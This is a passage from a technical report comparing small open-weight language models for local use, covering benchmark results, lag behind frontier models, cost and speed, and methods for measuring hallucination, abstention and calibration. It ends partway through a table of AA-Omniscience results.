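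Nanbeige4.3-33B, from the research team of the Chinese recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin, handles only text. At the same precision, its weights take up about 20 GB, which leaves less than 4 GB on a 24 GB card for everything else.

Owners of smaller cards can choose gpt-oss-20b or one of several recent models that the table leaves out. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B would need about 9 gigabytes of memory. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) gives it 11 points on the index, nearly twice the score of Muse Glimmer, a model twice its size. It was the highest-scoring model in that class for about two days, until Qwen4-35B-A3B came out.

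Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks older models on a separate scale, the Progress Index, which estimates general ability from results on many tests. On 20 November, Qwen3.8-27B had 303 points, K2 Horizon 7B had 263 and Gemma 4 31B had 254. K2 Horizon 7B therefore scored higher than Gemma 4 31B, which is eight months older and four times its size. The ranking does not show which of the two recalls more facts.

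Licences matter mainly to businesses. Qwen4-35B-A3B, Inkling 2 Mini, Nanbeige4.3-33B and gpt-oss-20b all use Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify a model and use it commercially. A business should read the terms on the download page before building a product on any of the other three.

### Easy and hard tests of the same model

Qwen3.8-27B has been out long enough to have scores on both older and newer tests, and they give opposite impressions.

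| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.8-27B | A stronger or paid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | 90.5% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 79.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The same kind of work, with newer and harder tasks | 5.6% | 30% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium effort) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 14.9% | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
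| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 expert questions from many disciplines | 15.3% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The Claude Sonnet figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Anthropic reported the FrontierCode score for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and may have used a different setup from the one used for Qwen's score. The HLE-Diamond comparison comes from *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

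GPQA questions are hard for people and designed to be hard to answer with a web search, but they are short and multiple choice. Terminal-Bench gives a model a working computer and a goal, such as building a piece of software, and then checks the result automatically. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is stricter, because a maintainer can reject a change that works. HLE-Diamond is a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that specialists wrote to be difficult for AI.

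Qwen3.8-27B completed 79.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only about 6% in version 4.0, so models should be ranked only by their scores on the same version.

Two things could explain the drop. The newer tasks are harder, and developers have had longer to train their models on material that resembles the old ones. Alex Ellis, a developer, emphasizes the second in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% against 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and enthusiasts concluded that local models were about 12% behind the best. Ellis replies that anyone can tune a model to a public test, and that this one uses issues from Python projects, where the code mostly does one thing at a time. Ellis's company writes distributed systems in Go, where many parts of a program run at once and depend on each other.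 On FrontierCode, the local model's score is less than a third of the leader's.

A local model can sometimes outscore a paid one, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort scored 11% on FrontierCode, below Qwen3.8-27B. But Sonnet used only about 31,000 tokens per index task, compared with 110,000 for Qwen, and would probably do better at a higher effort setting.

Models with the same overall score can have very different strengths. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares the two dense models that tie at 20 points:

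| Test | Nanbeige4.3-33B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 30% | 6% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 16% | 4% |
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks in business software) | 53% | 48% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 11% | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | 7% | 15% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office work, Elo rating) | 1162 | 1391 |

An Elo rating summarizes the results of pairwise comparisons as one number. On the usual scale, Qwen3.8-27B's 229-point lead means its work would win about 79% of direct comparisons with Nanbeige's. So although the two models score about the same on the index, Qwen is the better choice for reports and spreadsheets, while Nanbeige is worth trying first for automating command-line work.

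Qwen4-35B-A3B improves on both of them overall, but unevenly. It resolved 61.8% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering test, according to Qwen team results reported by 智东西. Two weeks earlier, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) had claimed the lead among open-weight models under 100 billion parameters with 48.2%. On FrontierCode, however, Qwen4 scored 16.1%, barely more than Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much larger model that needs more memory than a consumer card has, scored 27.1%. The new model seems to be much better at writing code that works but only slightly better at writing code that a maintainer would accept. The DeepSWE scores come from the models' own developers, who choose which tests to feature, so the independent index score is better evidence of a general improvement.

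### Why one model scored 52 in August and 20 in December

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page listed an Intelligence Index score of 52 in August 2026 and 20 by late November. The score was still 20 when Qwen4 came out in December. The model's weights had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had moved from version 4.1.1 of the index to version 5, which uses harder tests. The company's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as "legacy" evaluations.

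Benchmark companies have to switch to harder tests from time to time. Once most good models score 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and depend partly on faulty questions. Harder tests separate the models again, but their scores can't be compared with the old ones. For example, Epoch AI's 2025 data give gpt-oss-20b an index score of 49, almost twice the score of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is more than a year newer and far more capable.

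The score depends on which tests the company chose and how it weighted them, so a 20 doesn't mean that the model can do 20% of what people can do, or a third of what Claude Opus 5.5 can. It is mainly useful for comparing models tested on the same version. The median for open-weight models of similar size is 11, so Qwen3.8-27B is strong for its size.

Even small updates can matter. In November the index went from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 4.1, and the Qwen team's comparison of Qwen4 with its predecessor uses 4.1. Anyone who records a score should therefore also record the test version, the model version, its reasoning setting and the date.

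### How far local models trail the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that one top gaming card, such as an RTX 5090, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models small enough for a gaming card with the leading models of each period on four measures: GPQA Diamond, the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use at the time, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The lag on each measure is the time between the release of a leading model that reached a given score and the release of a small open-weight model that matched it.

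Three pairs from the lists illustrate this:

| Measure | Leading model | Small open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | o1, 75% (December 2024) | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% (July 2025) | About 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, old version | o1, 52 (December 2024) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, 53 (July 2025) | About 8 months |
| LMArena rating | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,367 (October 2024) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, 1,382 (July 2025) | About 9 months |

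Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open-weight models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so their lag behind frontier models may be somewhat longer in real use than benchmarks suggest. Qwen3.8-27B's scores fit this warning. It scored 90.5% on GPQA Diamond in August 2026, above the highest score in the 2025 lists, which was Grok 4's 87% in July 2025. By that test alone, it trailed the frontier by at most 13 months. It remains far behind the current leaders on HLE-Diamond and FrontierCode, but the lag in months is hard to work out because nobody ran the leading models of 2025 on these tests when those models came out.

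More recent figures from Epoch AI cover open-weight models of any size. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the leading open models, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, are much too large for a consumer GPU.

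The same Epoch AI data include a model at this report's size limit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba Cloud offers as qwen3.6-flash. It came out in April 2026 and has 145.2 points, which puts it between two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0 points, February 2025) and o3 (147.3 points, April 2025). It therefore reached its score roughly 12 to 14 months after the frontier did. The same calculation gives 10 to 12 months for its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

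The 2025 estimate still roughly held in spring 2026, with local models near or slightly beyond its upper end. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges span about 10 points for each of these models, which is too wide to tell whether the gap has grown. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B came later and may have narrowed it again. The best open-weight models of any size were about four months behind and the local ones about a year, so staying on one card adds roughly eight months to the lag.

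When the frontier moves quickly, a model that lags it by a year can fail at many tasks the newest models handle. The lag doesn't measure whether an older frontier model was good enough for a given job, and for many everyday uses it was. Someone who was happy with the best hosted assistant of early 2025 has reason to expect similar reasoning from a local model now, though not the same recall of obscure facts.

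### Long tasks

Most of the tests on which local models do badly require many steps. An agent, a program that lets the model use tools and act on the results, may have to read dozens of files, run commands and change its plan when one fails. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Two models that seem almost equally good in a short chat can therefore perform very differently as agents.

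Agents can recover from some mistakes, and reasoning mode helps. But a model can also get stuck without detecting it. Ellis counts infinite loops and hallucination among Qwen's worst traits, and finds that both are most frequent in models quantized to fit a consumer card.

Results also depend on the kind of long task. In business software, where each action has a definite result, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8-27B succeeded about half the time. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Nanbeige completed 30% of the tasks, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, while Qwen completed 6%. A weak result from one local model doesn't prove that all models of its size will fail, so it is worth trying another on a few real tasks before giving up.

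Developers are now training small models for such work. According to 智东西, the Qwen team based Qwen4's training on the actual workflows of various professions and tried to make the model finish tasks in fewer turns, with less reasoning in each. Qwen4 beat the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at automating office tasks and building code repositories, but did worse on command-line tasks and on APEX Agents, a test of professional work.

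Qwen4 and Inkling 2 Mini both offer a context window of a million tokens, which determines how much text they can take in. Finding the relevant passage in that text and keeping to a plan after 200 tool calls are separate abilities, so a long context window alone does not make a model good at long tasks. A home user's computer may also lack the memory for a context that long.

### Time and cost per task

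Small models compensate for their size partly by reasoning at length. In late November, Qwen3.8-27B took 28.8 minutes for an average index task at its highest setting, compared with a median of 15.6 minutes for similar models. Users can shorten this by lowering the reasoning effort, at some cost in quality:

| Reasoning setting | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20 | 28.8 |
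| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Off | 10 | 13.3 |

The low reasoning setting keeps four fifths of the score and takes about two thirds of the time, so it is a sensible default for ordinary work. Turning reasoning off halves the score.

These times come from hosted copies and change with the provider's speed. Artificial Analysis measured 38.2 minutes for the same model in its article of 20 November. The calculation divides the number of output tokens by the speed, and the same method works for a home computer. At 110,000 tokens per task, an RTX 3090 generating 43 tokens per second would need about 43 minutes, and an RTX 5090 generating 81 tokens per second would need about 23. Speculative decoding would shorten both times, while a long context would lengthen them.

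Processing the input can add to the wait. Over the whole index, Qwen3.8-27B received about 77 input tokens for every token it wrote, because an agent resends its growing history to the model at every step. Providers cache the part they have already processed and charge less for it. A local program also has to keep its context cache between steps, or the GPU will process the same text dozens of times.

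Models with fewer active parameters are faster. Inkling 2 Mini generated 38% more tokens per task than Qwen3.8-27B for the same score, but finished in 9.0 minutes instead of 38.2. On home hardware, a developer cited by 智东西 ran a 4-bit Qwen4-35B-A3B on an RTX 3090 at 123 tokens per second, close to the speed InsiderLLM measured. With an RTX 5060 Ti as a second card, the model still generated 85 tokens per second at a context of 200,000 tokens.

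When hosted by a provider, Qwen3.8-27B costs \$3.53 per average index task, Inkling 2 Mini \$0.59 and Qwen4-35B-A3B \$0.55. GPT-6 Luna, a small closed model from OpenAI, scores 28 and costs \$0.15. Someone willing to send text to a provider can therefore get better results than any of these local models give, and pay less than those models cost when hosted.

Running the model at home costs even less if the user already owns the card. An RTX 3090 uses up to 350 watts, so 43 minutes at full power takes about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, which costs a few cents in many places. This doesn't include the user's time or the electricity used by the rest of the computer. Local use makes the most financial sense for work that can run overnight.

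### Languages other than English

Much less is known about how well these models work in other languages. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index is included specifically to measure this. Artificial Analysis lists a multilingual knowledge test, Global-MMLU-Lite, among its additional evaluations, but the results don't count towards the index. A model could therefore gain five points on the index, as Qwen4 did over its predecessor, without improving in Portuguese or Swahili.

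Small models may well lose more accuracy than large ones in languages other than English. As model size decreases, recall fails first for rarely mentioned facts, and a fact that is common in English text may be rare in Hungarian. Many languages also need more tokens than English to express the same content, so answers take longer and documents fill more of the context. Both effects should be small for widely used languages and larger for those with little text online.

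The sensible approach is to test the model on the intended material, as Lausanne University Hospital did when it compared small models on its own French clinical records. A home user could more simply write 50 questions, ask each in English and the other language, and compare the answers. If the model fails in only one language, it probably has the knowledge but can't retrieve it well in that language. Asking in English and having the model translate its answer may then help. The user could also check whether the model admits uncertainty equally often in both languages, because its training on refusals and doubts may have been mostly in English.

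### What users report

Ellis gives the most detailed account of a small business that relies on local models. The company maintains infrastructure software, including OpenFaaS, and some of its customers have strict rules about their data. Ellis bought an RTX 6000 Pro workstation card, which paid for itself within two or three months and still serves one specific business purpose.

Claude and OpenAI's Codex do most of Ellis's programming, and Ellis rarely writes code by hand. Local models pay off in heavy, repeated use, where per-token charges would add up: agents that run in loops, automated analysis, and AI features inside a company's own products. For individual programmers, Ellis considers a subscription of about \$200 a month good value, since it buys the best available model at a price that is probably subsidised.

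Ellis still does not trust the local model to work unsupervised. It can get stuck in loops that waste hours if nobody stops them, and a hallucinated detail in infrastructure code can cause trouble far from the mistake. This is one company's experience with an unusually demanding kind of software, and it used the Qwen models of June 2026, so newer ones may behave better. But the company's card has several times the memory of a consumer card, so a home user running a more compressed copy can expect the same faults at least as often.

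Caktus divides its work similarly, using its RTX 5090 for everyday programming and its workstation card for planning and long sessions. Both firms find local models useful, but neither relies on a consumer card for its hardest work.

In a smaller trial of creative tasks, reporters at 智东西 asked Qwen4-35B-A3B for a web page with a 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model wrote a complete page with convincing depth in the background, but the pelican and bicycle looked like flat drawings. The reporters then uploaded a news photograph of Nvidia's chief executive surrounded by reporters and asked for an animated version. The model responded that it could not produce the requested image format and built an animated web page instead. The page kept the photograph's composition, with a seated man surrounded by cameras, but simplified the people and equipment into cartoons. Both results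 would do as first drafts, but Alibaba says it trained the model for this kind of task, so they may make the model look better than it is.

### Which tasks suit a local model

The table below lists tasks from best to least supported. The entries apply to one of the stronger models from this section, quantized to about 4 bits.

| Task | Evidence | Suitable for local use? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined programming, with tests and a human reviewer | 62% on DeepSWE for Qwen4 (developer's figure); daily use at Caktus | Yes |
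| Repeated analysis in large volumes, with regular checks | Ellis's company recovered the price of its card, though on workstation hardware | Yes, after a trial |
| Exam-style science questions | 90.5% on GPQA Diamond for Qwen3.8-27B | Yes, but the score overstates general ability |
| Drafts of web pages and simple animations | Two informal trials of Qwen4 | Yes, for drafts |
| Tasks in business software | 48% to 53% on AutomationBench-AA | Only if someone checks every result |
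| Work in languages other than English | Few results for current models | Unknown, so test first |
| Long tasks on the command line | 6% to 30% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Rarely |
| Code changes that a maintainer would accept as they are | 11% to 16% on FrontierCode 2.0 | Rarely |
| Specialist questions without documents or search | 7% to 15% on HLE-Diamond | No |
| Long work without supervision | Ellis reports loops and hallucinations | No |

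## How to measure whether a model admits what it does not know

Qwen3.8-27B's score of 15.3% on HLE-Diamond does not show whether its other replies were made-up answers or admissions of ignorance, because both earn zero points. A tester has to count the two separately and use a scoring rule under which abstaining can score higher than guessing.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess never does worse than an abstention, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

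Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models. They therefore argue that adding a few hallucination tests will achieve little while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

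Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this argument on four leading hosted models and 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a scoring rule and the answers were scored by that rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every error penalty tested. The results show that the choice of score can decide which methods look worthwhile, but not that developers who changed their scores would end up with models that hallucinate less.

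### A score that can reward abstaining

The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. The average result of answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To reward answering only when p is above a threshold t, the tester sets L to t ÷ (1 − t).

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | When answering pays |
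|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always, as on most tests |
| 0.5 | 1 | Above a 50% chance of being right |
| 0.75 | 3 | Above 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 | Above 90% |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the 2026 article gives the correct value of 3.)

The same rule appears on other scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so answering earns p − t on average. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues mostly gives 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a mistake. The best choice is the same on every scale, but scores from different scales are not comparable.

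How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong weight limit for an elevator. They propose stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, so that a model can guess when a mistake would be harmless and decline to answer when it would be serious, though a model may not follow the threshold.

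### The measures and a worked example

Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 30 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right ÷ all questions | 30% |
| Coverage | Answered ÷ all questions | 50% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | Right ÷ answered | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ all that were not right (20 ÷ 70) | 29% |
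| Net score | Percentage right − percentage wrong | +10 |

The net score is the scoring rule above with a threshold of 0.5, multiplied by 100. With a penalty of 3, the same replies would score −30, and with a penalty of 9 they would score −150. The score is zero when the threshold equals the accuracy on answered questions, here 60%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives a formula for a scale on which an abstention earns the threshold, t: the gain over always abstaining is coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t). A user who needs at least 75% of answers to be right would do better with no answers from this model than with all 50.

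The remaining measures need a confidence figure for each answer. Suppose the model gave 20 of its 50 answers a confidence of 90%, and 14 of these were right. It gave the other 30 a confidence of 50%, and 16 were right.

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester groups answers by confidence, often into ten equal ranges, and averages the groups' gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each. In an example with two groups, the first was right 70% of the time, 20 points away from its confidence, and the second was right 53% of the time, about 3 points away. The weighted average is 10 points.

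AUROC instead measures the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The 30 right and 20 wrong answers form 600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 196 pairs, and 308 pairs are ties. The AUROC is (196 + 154) ÷ 600, or 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

A model can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If the model had given all 50 answers a confidence of 60%, its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, so its confidence wouldn't help you decide which answers to check. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason. A model that gave every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98% would have a perfect AUROC but be far too confident in its mistakes.

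The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In the example it is 0.25, the same score the model would have got by giving every answer 50% confidence.

Leaving refusals out of these calculations can make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test with four options per question, therefore counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

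### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is the hallucination test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a version number. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models.

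The model gets no documents or search tool. It is told to give only the answer, but to say so if it does not know or needs more context, because saying so is better than answering wrongly. The test therefore measures whether a model abstains when explicitly encouraged to. A local model without such an instruction may well abstain less.

A second language model then grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. If a fuel's heating value is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Partially correct replies count as zero in the net score. In the hallucination rate, they count among the replies that were not correct, like abstentions.

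The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

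The test is limited to questions in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. Every question has an answer, so the test covers facts a model may lack, but not false premises or questions where the user has left something out, like the one about the dog's dose.

### Qwen3.8-27B, step by step

Artificial Analysis publishes two figures for Qwen3.8-27B on version 1.1, both at its highest reasoning setting: an accuracy of 17.30% and a non-hallucination rate of 71.38%. The second is 100% minus the hallucination rate, which is therefore 28.62%. The rest follows from these two:

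1. The model failed to give a correct answer to 100% − 17.30% = 82.70% of the questions.
2. Of these, 28.62% were wrong answers, which is 23.7% of all questions.
3. The other 59.0% of all questions were abstentions or partial answers. The two published figures do not separate them.
4. The net score is 17.3 − 23.7, or about −6.
5. Full answers, right or wrong, make up 41.0% of the replies, and 17.3 ÷ 41.0, or 42%, of those were right.

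In whole questions, that is 519 right, 710 wrong and 1,771 abstentions or partial answers. These counts match both published percentages. They give a net score of −6.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, using the definition on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

The model held back on most of what it did not know, yet only 42% of the full answers it gave were correct. For someone reading an answer, that figure matters more than the 71% non-hallucination rate, which is not the share of answers that can be trusted. However, the test questions are much harder than most people's everyday ones.

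### How each number misleads on its own

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model guesses when it does not know the answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question, but more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness, because a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which is better than Qwen3.8-27B's and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions.

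The rate can also make a knowledgeable model look bad, because the only questions it still misses are hard ones. If one model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, its hallucination rate is 50% (40 of the 80 it did not answer correctly). A model that answers 80 correctly and 15 wrongly has a rate of 75% (15 of 20), although it gives far fewer wrong answers.

Even people who write about these figures misread the hallucination rate, which is a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all questions. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on the old version of the test. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, which is 37% of the total, or about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website instead divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the ratio was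 1.51.

A model can inflate its accuracy on answered questions by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest. The net score, right answers minus wrong answers, is zero both for a model that always abstains and for one that always answers and is right half the time. It also gives the harm of a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit of a right one.

A model's overall score also depends on how a company weights the measures. In the Intelligence Index, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate 5%. Qwen3.8-27B gets 1.7 of its 20 index points from accuracy and 3.6 from its non-hallucination rate. A model that abstained on every question would get 5 points from its non-hallucination rate.

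The safest way to report a result is to give the number of correct, incorrect, partially correct and abstaining replies. Readers can then calculate any measure that does not require confidence scores.

### How graders treat vague replies

A grader needs a rule for answers that combine a guess with an admission of uncertainty, such as "Possibly 15 June, but I am not sure." The grading instructions published by Jackson and colleagues include a similar case, in which a model replies that it is not aware who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply is graded "not attempted" because the model stated that it did not know. Under this rule, a model could put "I don't know, but it could be" before every guess and never lose a point, even though its users would still see the same wrong guesses.

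A reply that hedges without plainly saying "I don't know" is harder to classify, and how it is classified can change the result considerably. Suppose the grader had counted 150 hedged wrong guesses among Qwen3.8-27B's 3,000 replies as abstentions. Counting them as wrong would raise the hallucination rate from 29% to 35% and lower the net score from −6 to −11.

Moon measured how much graders differ in a study of small open models. On 240 random replies, two language models used as graders, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% and 95.4% of the time. A fixed program that matched answers against a list and looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence agreed with them 83.8% of the time. Using the program instead of Qwen3-30B-A3B reversed the conclusion on two of the study's seven hypotheses, including whether the models' decisions to answer followed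 their stated confidence.

Replacing one good language model with another as the grader seems to matter less. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the graders of three tests, including AA-Omniscience, and most models' scores on the overall index changed by less than a point. This is only weak evidence, because at the current weights a 10-point change in the hallucination rate would move the index by only half a point.

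### Testing one's own installation

A home user can run a smaller test on their own copy in an afternoon or two, depending on how long the model reasons. No standard prescribes the mix of questions, but this is a reasonable start:

| Questions | Number | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts, such as the capital of Australia | 50 | The right answer |
| Facts from fairly obscure to very obscure | 150 | The right answer or "I don't know" |
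| Questions with no available answer | 50 | An abstention, a correction or a request for the missing information |

Questions about well-known facts show whether a model abstains too much. Questions about obscure facts should come mainly from the user's own field, with answers checked in a reliable source. The public questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 can fill gaps, since models score nearly the same on them as on the private questions. Another source is PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. Moon took 50 questions from each tenth of its popularity range to cover both famous and obscure subjects.

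The last group should mix questions about invented people, questions with false premises, such as Einstein's second Nobel Prize, and questions that omit a necessary detail. These have no correct answer, so they belong in a separate tally of how often the model made something up. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly excludes such questions from its calibration figures but includes them in its abstention counts.

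Before starting, the user should record the exact model file, program version, chat template, reasoning setting and prompt, and keep them the same for every question. The prompt should be the one the user will use in practice. Each question should go in a new chat, with search and other tools turned off. Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 without reasoning and 0.6 with it, unless the developer recommends another value. It allows 16,384 output tokens without reasoning and the model's maximum with it. Repeating the test with an added line that permits "I don't know" shows how much the results depend on the prompt's wording.

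Grading 250 short replies by hand takes perhaps two hours and is the most reliable method. The user has to decide how to grade hedged guesses before collecting any replies. The simplest rule is to label them separately and calculate the results twice, once counting them as abstentions and once grading them as right or wrong. Empty or unfinished replies also need their own label. For larger tests, both of Moon's language-model graders are small enough to run at home. The grader should come from a different family than the model under test, and the user should check at least 50 of its grades by hand. Even at 97% agreement, about 6 of 200 replies will have the wrong label.

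With so few questions, chance has a large effect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual textbook error bars fail with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model makes no mistakes on 50 questions, for example, the textbook formula gives an error margin of zero. That paper and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data:

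(p + z²/2n ± z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) ÷ n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula p is the observed share, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose that, on the 200 questions with answers, the model does as well as in the earlier example, with 60 right, 40 wrong and 100 abstentions:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| Coverage | 50% | 43% to 57% |
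| Accuracy on answered questions | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Hallucination rate | 29% | 22% to 37% |
| Net score | +10 | About 0 to +20 |

The interval for the net score comes from the usual approximation because the score is not a simple proportion. The margins of error are widest for measures that use only some of the questions. For example, a model that made no errors on the 50 questions without an answer could still have a true error rate of up to 7%. Halving the margins takes about four times as many questions.

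Two settings or two quantized files are easier to compare than these intervals suggest if both are run on the same questions, because the user only has to look at the questions on which the outcome changed. If 15 replies went from wrong to abstaining and 5 went the other way, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 could easily arise by chance. The user should also check that the number of right answers has not fallen, because a setting that makes the model abstain more may also make it withhold right answers.

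## What tests of small open models have found

By April 2026, the best local models had caught up with GPT-5 on overall ability but gave far more wrong answers to factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5-27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on the Intelligence Index of the time, and that Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at low effort. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions, Qwen3.5-27B had a net score of −42 and Gemma 4 31B had −45, while GPT-5 had −10 at both effort levels.

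The two local models made up for this by scoring higher on tests of skill. Qwen scored 55 on a combined measure of agent work, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. Gemma answered 23% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, compared with 18% for GPT-5 at low effort.

Small models get few obscure questions right because they can store only a limited number of facts. That limit doesn't explain their wrong answers, since the test's prompt invites them to abstain when they lack a fact. Recent events don't explain the wrong answers either, since Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the original questions first became answerable in 2025.

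### Similar knowledge, very different amounts of guessing

The next table uses version 1.1 of the test. The previous section worked through Artificial Analysis' figures for Qwen3.8-27B, and the same calculation works for those in its *Gemma 4 31B* and *Inkling Small*. Inkling Small, from Thinking Machines, has 266 billion total parameters, far too many for a consumer card. The two hosted models were among the top three on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard before the mid-November releases. Their figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

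| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Right among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (hosted) | 59% | 5% | 37% | +54 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (hosted) | 68% | 22% | 10% | +46 | 76% |
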